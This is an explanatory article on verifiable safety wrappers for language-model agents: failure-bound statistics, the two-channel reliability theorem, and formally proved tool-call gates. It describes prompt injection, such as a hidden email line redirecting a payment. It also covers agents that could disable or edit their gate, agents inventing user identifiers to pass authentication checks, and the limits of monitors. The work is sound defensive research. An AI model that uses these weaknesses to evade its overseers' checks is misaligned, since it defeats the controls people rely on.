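# Verifiable safety wrappers for language-model agents: simple filters with quantified failure bounds

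## What a safety wrapper is and what a failure bound says

A language model on its own produces only text. An agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the text, for example by sending email, running commands or moving money. A safety wrapper is any component outside the model that filters its inputs or outputs or restricts its actions. Because a wrapper can be a short piece of ordinary code, engineers can sometimes prove it correct or quantify how often it fails, even when they can do neither for the model, which may have billions of learned parameters.

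Agents work in a loop. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a widely studied form of this loop as a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation. The model writes its reasoning and then proposes a tool call, a structured request such as "send this message to this address". Software outside the model executes the call and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then proposes the next call. An episode is one bounded task, and its horizon is the largest number of actions it may contain.

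An assistant that reads a company's inbox, answers routine messages and pays invoices might receive a supplier's email containing a line of white text on a white background that tells it to send the next payment to a new account. Hiding instructions in content an agent reads, in order to redirect it, is called prompt injection. A wrapper could act on the input by removing the line before the model reads the email, on the output by checking a drafted reply for confidential figures, or on the action by holding the payment call while it looks up the account number. A wrapper that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed tool call before it takes effect is called a gate, and the policy is the set of rules that says which sequences of actions are allowed.

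Where a filter is placed matters, because the text that goes into an agent is a poor guide to what the agent then does. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, measured this gap while testing a gate that their own company makes. They had an agent follow the documentation of 39 "skills", which are packaged instructions from a public registry, and recorded the 144 commands it executed. Only 2 of the commands appeared word for word in the documentation. About a third (34.7%) had a type of consequence, such as running code from the internet, that no code block in the document had.

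### Why engineers verify the wrapper

Testing alone is too slow to show that a system will almost never fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the arithmetic in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If a system runs for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failure is only about even. Commercial aircraft must have no more than roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take around 115,000 years to show by testing alone. Aircraft makers reach the target because they also examine the design. An engineer who is already 95% confident that a system contains no faults can treat n failure-free hours as evidence for about 10n more.

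We lack that prior confidence in a language model because its behaviour comes from training, and nobody understands its internal operation well enough to argue that faults are absent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and relying on a simpler guard for safety. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe while it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the position, and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. Inside the block, the learned controller's actions are unrestricted.

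The approach works less well when the check depends on interpreting the world. A guard for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding them usually takes machine learning, which brings back the original problem. In an office assistant, ordinary code can compare an account number with a list, but it cannot tell whether an email is threatening.

The conditions that such a guard should meet are older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances, some of whom might write hostile programs. The proposed defence was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

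- nobody can tamper with the mechanism;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness people can assure.

In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equated "small enough" with being capable of proof. One real product, the operating system GCOS III, fell short because most of it ran with memory checks suspended, so the checks did not always apply. Counting the whole operating system as the mechanism did not solve the problem, because the system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

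Agents make all three requirements harder to meet. Constant invocation is difficult because a monitor placed where the agent's software dispatches tool calls receives only the actions that the agent declares (*Kairos*, 2026). A declared call may be "run this script", and the script may do anything. *Kairos* places its monitor lower, at the machine's input and output layer, where it handles every event in both directions. *Tether* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents that type commands into a terminal. It traces the system calls a command makes and over-approximates the command's effects, because system calls alone are not enough to reconstruct the exact flow of data.

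Tamper resistance is no easier to achieve. Taneja and Weber concede that their gate runs on the same machine as the agent, so the agent could edit the configuration file that installs the gate. Their signed log would expose later changes to the record, but it would not stop an agent from switching the gate off. *Tether* notes that many production systems use a second language model to review proposed commands. That reviewer may be useful, but like the first model, it plainly fails Anderson's third requirement, which concerns size.

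### Misses and false blocks

A wrapper can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a violating action or text that the wrapper lets through, and a false block is a compliant one that it stops. Suppose the policy for the email-and-payments assistant allows payments only to accounts on an approved list and requires a signature for payments above €500. Letting through a €4,000 payment to an unknown account would be a miss. It would be a false block if the gate stopped a €200 payment to a listed supplier because someone typed a space in the account number.

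The miss rate is the share of violating actions that get through, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that the wrapper stops. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it can hide a high miss rate. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recount a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 judged whether plans for rearranging blocks were valid. It rejected 1 of 55 valid plans, a false-block rate under 2%, but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones, a miss rate of 84%. Its overall accuracy was 61%. GPT-4 is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but accuracy can mislead in the same way for any judge.

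Lowering one rate often raises the other. For example, a gate that blocks every payment has no misses, but it also blocks every legitimate one. According to *Kairos*, whether an action is authorised often depends on where a piece of data came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody wrote down in advance. A monitor that can only answer yes or no must then err towards either refusing legitimate work or allowing attacks. *Kairos* reduces this problem by holding an action's effect in a staging area and deciding whether to allow it only when it is about to become permanent.

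False blocks also depend on the policy, so they are hard to report as a property of the gate alone. Taneja and Weber decline to give a single rate for this reason. In their test, an operator who wants to review everything would be interrupted 170 times over 53 skills, or 3.2 times per skill, compared with 0.5 times per skill for an operator who lets ordinary commands run unattended.

### Three kinds of claim

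"This gate stops unauthorised payments" can mean several things. The strongest is that a proof covers every possible input. In *Agenra* (2026), a monitor checks tool calls with a compiled core written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. The core's functions have such proofs, so hostile wording in an email cannot trigger an untested case. In practice, the guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold. For *Agenra* this includes the compiler, the path from the monitor to the tools, and the descriptions of what each tool does. If a company directory returns the wrong address for a supplier, the monitor follows its rule correctly and the message still goes to the wrong place.

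A probability bound is weaker and often easier to get. For example, we might have 95% confidence that the gate misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 violating payments, provided that the test payments were drawn independently from the same source as future ones. A bound stated with its assumptions is called a certificate. Such a certificate can come from test counts or from conformal calibration, which sets a model's decision threshold from labelled examples.

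A failure rate measured on a test set does not guarantee the same rate in use. In a separate test, Taneja and Weber ran an agent on 53 skills that a registry had cleared. The agent attempted a prohibited kind of action in 23 of them, and the gate stopped all 23. The measured miss rate is zero, but their 95% interval for the block rate runs from 85.2% to 100%, so a true miss rate of nearly 15% remains possible. The interval applies only to agents like the one tested, which was following benign instructions. Taneja and Weber do not assume an adversary who knows how the gate reads commands and writes them to evade it.

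### What a clean test record is worth

The step from a measured rate to a bound is short. Let p be the true miss rate, and let a tester try n independent violating actions. The chance that the gate stops all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a clean record would be a surprise, and the tester can rule out every p for which that chance falls below 5%. The limit is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

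The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With ten clean trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is 25.9% (the rule gives 30%, because it is inaccurate for so small a sample). Fifty-nine clean trials lower the bound to 5%. Getting it below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956.

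The simple formula applies only when there are no failures. The usual replacement is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures in n independent trials. After k failures, its one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly 5%. When k = 0, this limit is the same as the formula above. The table applies it to the payments gate.

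| Misses observed | Upper limit after 30,000 trials | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 10,000 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 10,000 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 in 10,000 | about 105,000 |

The two-sided version allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and adds a lower limit. With 23 successes out of 23, Taneja and Weber's interval therefore allows a miss rate of up to 14.8%, where the one-sided limit would be 12.2%. Less demanding targets need far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), on the reliability of learned control policies, reports that certifying a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence takes about 45 episodes without a failure, and that the number rises steeply once the observed rate comes near the target. The lower limit is often uninformative for rare events. It is zero when a test produces no harmful outputs, as *Sound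 Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) found when sampling from a model.

The 25.9% limit is the highest failure rate consistent with ten clean trials at 95% confidence, though it is easily misread as the chance that the next action fails. Taneja and Weber calculate that someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would put that chance at 1 in 12 after ten clean trials. The 95% means that the procedure gives a limit at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.

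The procedure also requires the tester to freeze the wrapper and fix the number of trials before looking at results. A tester who stops once the results look good needs a different method. The trials must also be independent, and shared authors or prompts can violate this condition, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*. Thirty thousand test payments generated from thirty templates may provide little more evidence than thirty independent trials.

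To bound the miss rate at 1 in 10,000, all 30,000 trials must be violating actions. If a month of real use includes 30,000 payments, of which 30 broke the policy and all 30 were stopped, the bound on the miss rate is still 9.5%. Records from supervised use can also mislead. Taneja and Weber point out, about their own scheme for giving agents more freedom, that if a human reviewer was rejecting the bad actions, the clean record is evidence of how well the reviewer performed.

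### From one step to a whole episode

The chance of a failure during an episode can be much higher than the per-action bound, because agents act many times. Suppose the gate misses 1% of violating payments, and a hijacked assistant attempts 50 of them in one episode. If misses are independent, the chance that the gate misses at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

The union bound gives a rougher answer but requires fewer assumptions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which here is 50 × 1% = 50%. This limit holds however the steps depend on each other. If all 50 payments go to the same account, and the gate either catches them all or misses them all, the true risk may be only 1%. If the gate never misses more than one of the payments, the risk is the full 50%. Someone who does not know which case applies should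 use 50%.

Under the union bound, keeping the risk of any miss in a 50-step episode below 1% requires a per-step miss rate below 1 in 5,000. Showing that a filter meets that rate takes about 15,000 trials without a miss. The risk grows quickly over longer periods. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions lead to five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

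A bound that adds failure probabilities holds even when the failures are dependent, but one that multiplies them may not. If two reviewers each miss 1% of violations, multiplying suggests that both miss only 1 in 10,000. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this reasoning on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. With that much overlap, two reviewers that each miss 1% would both miss about 0.95%, so the second would catch few of the violations the first missed. Multiplying the failure probabilities of a model and its guard therefore needs separate justification.

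The union bound still requires the 1% figure to hold for the steps that occur in deployment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for agents attempting a dangerous task in several stages. Its bound holds if the chance of passing each stage is no higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this. An assistant that learns from each refusal what the gate blocks could violate the condition.

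They also show that the number of attempts a bound covers depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases. With four stages and ten clean tests of each, we can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the same tests support that bound for only 10 attempts. An injected email that adds a new payee to the address book makes progress that is kept, since the payee will still be there the next day.

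### A listed event is not all harm

Each of these bounds applies to an event that someone has specified, such as a payment to an unlisted account. *Agenra* notes that the monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy, however complete the proof. Some harms involve no forbidden action. Taneja and Weber describe skills that their gate would be unable to detect, although a registry's scanners flagged them. One uses individually unremarkable calls to automate an account while avoiding detection. Another gives an agent far more access to private data than its purpose requires.

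Stopping most of the listed actions may not make the task safe either. Dantas and colleagues studied customer-service-style agents and found that enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. This is a single study and needs replication, but the payments assistant has the same weakness. A gate that catches every unlisted account will still let through a €400 payment on a forged invoice if the attacker has taken over a listed supplier's account.

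## The two-channel theorem for a complex system guarded by a simple one

A method from the nuclear industry can justify multiplying the figure for a complex system by the figure for its guard. Sizewell B, a British power station, has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so regulators required it to fail no more than 1 in 1,000 times when the reactor needed it. The secondary channel is hard-wired and does much less, so a claim that it has no design faults is at least believable. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how much a claim of that kind contributes to the case for the whole system's reliability.

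A demand is an occasion on which the system must act. Channel A is the complex channel and channel B is the simple one. For the email-and-payments assistant, a demand could be an incoming message with an injected instruction. The model is channel A and fails if it proposes the forbidden payment, while the gate is channel B and fails if it lets the payment through.

### Why two measured failure rates do not multiply

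Multiplying the failure rates of two channels assumes that they fail independently, as it did for the two reviewers earlier. Experiments with separately written versions of the same program have repeatedly contradicted this assumption, because some demands are harder than others for every programmer.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let 1% of demands be hard, and let each channel fail on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall. But both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 1 in a million that multiplying gives. In general,

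P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB),

where θA and θB are the chances that channels of each kind fail on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands are hard for both. In the example it accounts for 99% of the joint failures.

The second channel still cuts failures from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But an assessor rarely knows the covariance and has no easy way to estimate it. Testing the two channels together would measure their joint failure rate directly, but that takes as many trials as any other test of a rare event.

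### Replacing a failure rate with a probability of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by considering whether B is perfect. They call a channel perfect if it will never violate the critical safety properties, however long it stays in use. Perfection differs from correctness, which is relative to a detailed specification that may itself be wrong. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is not perfect.

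On any demand, A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect. The system is safe whenever A works, and also whenever B is perfect. Only one combination leaves room for failure, so

P(system fails) = P(system fails | A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).

The first factor is hard to estimate, so the proof sets it to 1, its largest possible value. This amounts to assuming that an imperfect B fails every time A does. What remains is

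P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

Imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, and it was settled when the engineers finished building it. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere says nothing about whether A will fail on today's demand. (Learning that B had *failed* today would be different, because it would suggest that today's demand is a hard one.) The first term is therefore just pA, and

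P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

With 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands.

A finished program either has a flaw or does not, so it can sound odd to speak of the probability that it is imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this probability with two urns. One holds every demand the system could face, with a black ball for each demand that A gets wrong. The other holds every program that comparable teams, using the same methods, might have written for B's job, with a black ball for each flawed program. Building the system is a single draw from the second urn, and each demand is then a new draw from the first.

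The 1 in 100 means that, of 100 such projects, 99 would produce a guard that never misses and one would produce a guard that might miss every time A fails. This differs from a miss rate, and the difference is large over long use. If a system failed independently on 1 in 100,000 demands, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 demands would be about 9.5%. Under the theorem, that chance is at most 1% for any number of demands, because a perfect guard remains perfect however long it is used.

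### An agent under determined attack

The figure for A came from randomly chosen demands. An attacker who can rewrite an injected email until the model obeys does not choose at random, and the safe assumption is that A eventually fails. Setting pA to 1 gives

P(system fails) ≤ 1 × pB = 1 in 100.

The bound now gives no credit for the model's good behaviour and depends only on the probability that the guard, B, is imperfect. It no longer requires independence, because the probability that A fails and B is imperfect can never exceed the probability that B is imperfect. A value of pA between 0 and 1 would require independence. An attacker could violate that assumption by targeting only the companies whose gates have a known hole, which would make A's failures more common where B is imperfect.

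Testing can improve the failure bound for a guard working alone, provided the demands are random. Rushby's slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* bound the failure rate of a single channel by the probability that it is imperfect times its failure rate if it is imperfect. Nuclear engineers who want a rate of 1 in 10,000 usually demonstrate it by testing alone. If verification supported a 1 in 10 chance of imperfection, tests would only need to show a rate of 1 in 1,000. An attacker removes this benefit too, because someone who has found a flaw that random payments would trigger once in a million tries can trigger it on every try.

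### Uncertainty about the estimates

The proof treats pA and pB as known numbers. They describe what Littlewood and Rushby call aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty about events, such as whether a coin will land heads. An assessor also has epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the numbers themselves, such as whether the coin is fair. More tosses reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

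Dependence returns through the assessor's uncertainty about the two numbers. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the designers understood the task well or badly. If they understood it well, A fails on 2 in 10,000 demands and B has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If they understood it badly, both figures are nine times as high. The averages are the familiar 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is 1.64 in 100,000, 64% above the product of the averages. To account for this dependence, the assessor needs a joint distribution over both numbers, and few people can say how their beliefs about one depend on their beliefs about the other.

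Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to collect every shared worry, such as a misread requirement or a common sensor, into one probability C. They then assume that if such a fault exists, the system fails on every demand:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates with the shared faults left out. British nuclear guidance does not accept claims below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults. Using that value for C with the same figures for A and B doubles the bound to about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would shrink their product to 1 in 100 million, yet the total would stay near 1 in 100,000 because of C.

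For an agent, C could be much larger. If the gate looks up suppliers in an address book that the agent can edit, one injected email may defeat both the agent and the gate. With a 5% chance of a shared weakness like this, the bound under attack rises from 1% to nearly 6%, and proving more about the gate's code would barely lower it.

Littlewood and Povyakalo give a different method that requires no assumption about dependence. The assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts. Someone who is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. This method applies the union bound again, this time to the assessor's own errors, and a similar worst-case sum is available for several detectors.

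The result is a confidence statement, and converting it into an expected failure rate can give a much worse figure. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands and 95% confident that B fails on fewer than 1 in 100. The worst-case average failure rate is about 5%, because the two 5% doubts could coincide and the system could always fail in those cases. If the assessor can also be certain that A's rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and B's no worse than 1 in 10, the worst-case average falls to about 5 in a million. This lower figure depends mostly on certainty about the worst case, which is hard to establish for a language model facing new attacks.

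The same difficulty arises in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a case that relies on monitoring incidents and on taking a model offline in time. The same team and budget may serve both functions, which would link the claims about them in ways that simple probability rules don't account for.

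### When the alarm does damage

So far, adding B could only help. A reactor shutdown is usually safe, but some systems have no harmless way to stop, and an unnecessary alarm can then cause an accident. Littlewood and Rushby handle this with a separate analysis of a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm when it sees a violation. Their bound on risk per unit of time is

c₁ × (M₁ + FA × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + FB × P₂).

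Here c₁ is the loss from a miss and c₂ the loss from a false alarm. FA is the rate at which the working system violates safety, and FB is the rate at which an imperfect monitor raises false alarms. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the monitor is imperfect with respect to misses and false alarms, respectively. M₁ and M₂ cover faults in parts the two channels share.

A miss requires faults in both the system and the monitor, but a fault in the monitor alone can cause a false alarm. A P₁ of 1 in 1,000 already removes most of the risk from misses. P₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless false alarms do little harm or tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

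In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset the equipment that carried it, but the roll rates were real. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have helped.

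Trying to avoid false alarms can also make a monitor miss real problems. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They favor monitoring how fuel is distributed between tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause many alarms.

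For the payments assistant, a false block usually means a late invoice. A false block could do more harm when an agent moves customer records in two steps, if the gate allows the first step, which deletes the originals, and then blocks the second.

### Guards that are almost perfect

Testing can't easily distinguish a perfect guard from one that fails once in a billion demands, because even the imperfect guard would almost certainly complete a long run without failures. Zhao and colleagues found in earlier work that, under cautious assumptions about an assessor's prior beliefs, even an endless record without failures might not raise confidence in perfection.

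Their 2017 paper therefore relaxes the target. A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is at most some tiny number ε, chosen so that a failure during the system's whole life is unlikely. A reactor that expects 100 demands in 50 years needs an ε of about 1 in 10,000 for a 99% chance of seeing none. If pB is now the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

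P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The first term covers the cases where B is quasi-perfect, since the system cannot fail more often than B does. The second term is the bound from the original theorem, and it is all that remains when ε is zero. With an ε of 1 in a million and the usual figures for A and B, the bound is about 1.1 in 100,000.

Tests can now strengthen the case for B, but very many are needed. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' illustrative upper bounds on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect when ε is 1 in a million. The bounds hold with at least 90% confidence, and each column uses a different belief about how likely perfection was before testing.

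| Tests without a failure | Perfection at least 22% likely beforehand | Perfection at least 90% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

In the first column, 100,000 clean tests make almost no difference. Clean tests distinguish guards that meet the target from those that narrowly miss it only when the number of tests is well above 1/ε, which is a million here. With fewer tests, an assessor relies mostly on the prior belief.

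Quasi-perfection is also a poor fit for an agent under attack, because ε is a rate over randomly chosen demands. A gate with one exploitable input may be quasi-perfect in ordinary use but fail every time against an attacker who knows that input. A strictly perfect gate has no such input, so it would not fail in either situation.

### What the argument supports for AI

Bloomfield and Rushby have applied this reasoning to AI, with the learned component as channel A. Their main reservation is that the guard may rely on an inaccurate model of the world. In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they argue that any system acting in the world needs a model of it to decide what to do, and that nobody can assure the model's accuracy when machine learning builds it, as in a self-driving car. A guard that uses the same model inherits its errors, much as the monitor on Flight 903 inherited a wrong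 assumption about which roll rates were possible. A payments gate that only compares account numbers and amounts with a list mostly avoids this problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, arrange systems by how much of the work AI does. At one end, AI only handles perception in an otherwise conventional machine. Agents built on a general-purpose language model are near the other end, and their correct behaviour is hard even to specify. Bloomfield and Rushby want external checks across the whole range, but they accept that checking such agents will probably involve more AI. They call for AI checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

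That is reasonable engineering advice, but the theorem does not cover it. A learned checker has a failure rate and cannot credibly be called perfect, so the covariance term returns. That term can be large for two instances of the same model, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' test showed. The guarantee applies to the parts of an agent's work that a simple rule can check, which may not be the parts that worry its users most.

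Bloomfield and Rushby go further and urge engineers to stop trying to align AI models, because they consider aligning opaque systems intractable. The two-channel argument supports this advice less than it supports their case for guards. With B's figure fixed at 1 in 100, a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary demands gives a failure bound a thousand times lower than one that always fails. If a harm falls outside the properties B checks, the model's own behaviour may also be the only protection against it.

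### Where a number for B could come from

Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a thoroughly verified simple channel. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so their example uses the cautious end of the range. The evidence they have in mind is a formal specification that there is good reason to think captures the critical property, a proof that the code meets it, and tests without a failure. Policy engines with machine-checked proofs are the obvious candidates for such values among agent wrappers.

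One failure during the final assessment invalidates the claim, and they would then replace the whole channel. This standard is severe for a gate whose owner edits the rules every week. Each edit produces a new channel B, and the old evidence applies only to the extent that someone can show it is still valid after the change.

Track records are of limited help in estimating the chance of imperfection. Engineers have verified aircraft software intensively for decades, and Rushby gives two possible explanations for its safety record. The chance of imperfection may be below 1 in a billion, or it may be only about 1 in 10,000, with heavy testing, for which the manufacturers claim no credit, accounting for the rest of the safety. Rushby does not know which is true. Agent gates have no comparable history. The 22% in the table above is loosely based on an old experiment in which 6 of 27 versions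 of a program showed no failures under extensive testing, which is a weak basis for estimating the figure for a modern policy engine.

Proving software correct reduces doubt about it but does not remove it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, lists three remaining doubts: whether the models behind the proof are valid, whether the proved properties are the right ones, and whether the tools worked. An assessor could estimate a probability for each kind of failure and add them. For the payments gate, these might be 0.5% for a wrong rule, 0.4% for a route to the bank that avoids the gate, and 0.1% for a fault in the compiler or proof checker. The union bound then gives 1%, the figure used throughout the example. These numbers are invented, but each doubt calls for different work. A second team could write the rule independently, and testers could spend a month looking for a way round the gate.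 A better proof of the code would reduce neither of the two larger doubts.

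## Gates for tool calls whose rules are formally proved

A proof about a gate can cover the program that applies the rules, the rules themselves, or both. *Tether*, written mostly by researchers at Google, covers both for agents that type commands into a terminal. Its proofs apply to a simplified record of what each command did. Producing that record takes a good deal of ordinary software, which the researchers could test but not prove correct.

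### From a proposed command to a verdict

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a company's sensitive inventory file and to upload harmless status reports to an outside website. It proposes three commands: upload the report, overwrite the report with the inventory, and upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the gate should allow the first and block the second, so it has to record that the report now contains sensitive data.

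*Tether* labels every file and network address by how confidential its content is (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and whether that content is trusted. The agent has the same kind of label, covering everything it has read so far. The gate also records whether the agent has ordinary or administrator privileges. When data from several sources mix, the result takes the strictest confidentiality and trust levels among them.

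The policy's rules refer to 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. Each rule names an action and a condition on labels or lists. A simple rule allows uploads of Public files and denies all other uploads. If several rules match an action, a single denial stops it.

The second upload goes through these steps:

1. The gate runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so no change reaches the real files. A local proxy holds the outgoing web request.
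2. A tracer records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. Here they open the report, read it and connect to the website.
3. An inference component turns these calls into an abstract action, "upload the report to this website".
4. The monitor, a Lean program, looks up the report's label. The earlier copy changed it from Public to Sensitive, so the rule denies the upload.
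5. The gate drops the held request and discards the disposable layer. After an "allow" verdict it would have forwarded the request and made any file changes permanent.

Labels keep the rule short because the Sensitive label would follow the inventory even if the agent passed it through ten temporary files. *Tether* contrasts this with Dogwood, a monitor from Amazon Web Services that logs past events but doesn't use labels. Dogwood needs a separate rule for each number of copies, so a rule for two copies misses a chain of three. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block unrelated reports.

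### What Lean checks and what only tests cover

Four theorems hold for every policy in this language. Adding permissive rules cannot undo a denial, and no rule can bypass a second policy that the main one requires. The order of the rules makes no difference. A denied action does not change the labels or privileges.

The researchers also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy from their experiments. For example, Secret data never leaves the local network, and the agent cannot gain administrator privileges after reading sensitive or untrusted data. These properties hold however many allowed actions the agent takes. The proofs use induction, showing that each property holds at the start and that no allowed action can break it. A language model wrote the proofs, but this adds little doubt because Lean checks every step.

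None of this shows that the abstract actions match what a command did. If the inference component missed the copy, the report would keep its Public label, and the monitor would apply its rule correctly to an inaccurate record.

The researchers tested this component with random chains of file operations. For each chain, they worked out the correct labels directly, carried out the same operations with randomly chosen shell commands, and compared the results. They also had a language model try to steal a file or change a protected one. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the software, as they fixed the flaws it found. The zero comes from only ten tasks of up to 15 rounds each. If each task counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 25.9%.

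The trusted base is therefore large for a verified gate. It includes the operating system kernel, the tracer, the driver for the disposable layer, the network proxy, the inference component, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. It also includes the starting labels. In the experiments, files that nobody had labelled started as Public.

When a program reads one file and then writes another, the gate counts this as moving data from the first to the second. This rule can block harmless actions, but it avoids missing real transfers. For instance, a command that searches every file on the machine counts as reading all the secret ones.

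The researchers measured both kinds of error by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents do software work with or without a harmful side task. The gate blocked all 344 attacks in scope and 74 of 1,590 benign runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the benign runs. When the researchers gave it the policy in writing, those figures fell to 89.2% and 3.5%.

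The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers developed the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs and revising them. The 344 attacks were therefore not a fresh test, and the 0.9% upper limit from the formula for clean trials does not apply. "In scope" also excludes commands that leave background processes running, database queries, and attacks that only someone reading the content could recognise, such as sabotaged code in a file the agent may edit. *Tether* reports that this last group made up 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other.

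Even a low false-block rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If 1 run in 100 contained an attack, about 82% of the runs this gate blocked would be benign. Some of those blocks might still be welcome, because 50 of the 74 false blocks in the test stopped unrequested edits to protected system files.

### Turning written instructions into rules

A language model also drafted the rules in *Tether*, starting from general safety goals. Three other projects start from more specific instructions in ordinary language. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) formalises the rulebooks of customer-service agents. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) turns a user's security request into Python code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates instructions into Cedar, an access-rule language from Amazon Web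 Services.

| Project | Who writes the rules | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Tether* | A language model, in rounds of revision | The rule language, and seven properties of one policy |
| Sankar and colleagues | A language model drafts them and people correct them | The gate's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules |
| Miculicich and colleagues | A language model writes the rules and the conditions they must meet | The code meets those conditions |
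| Mondl and colleagues | A language model, with a second model as critic | Nothing about the match with the instructions; automatic checks find contradictions and rules with no effect |

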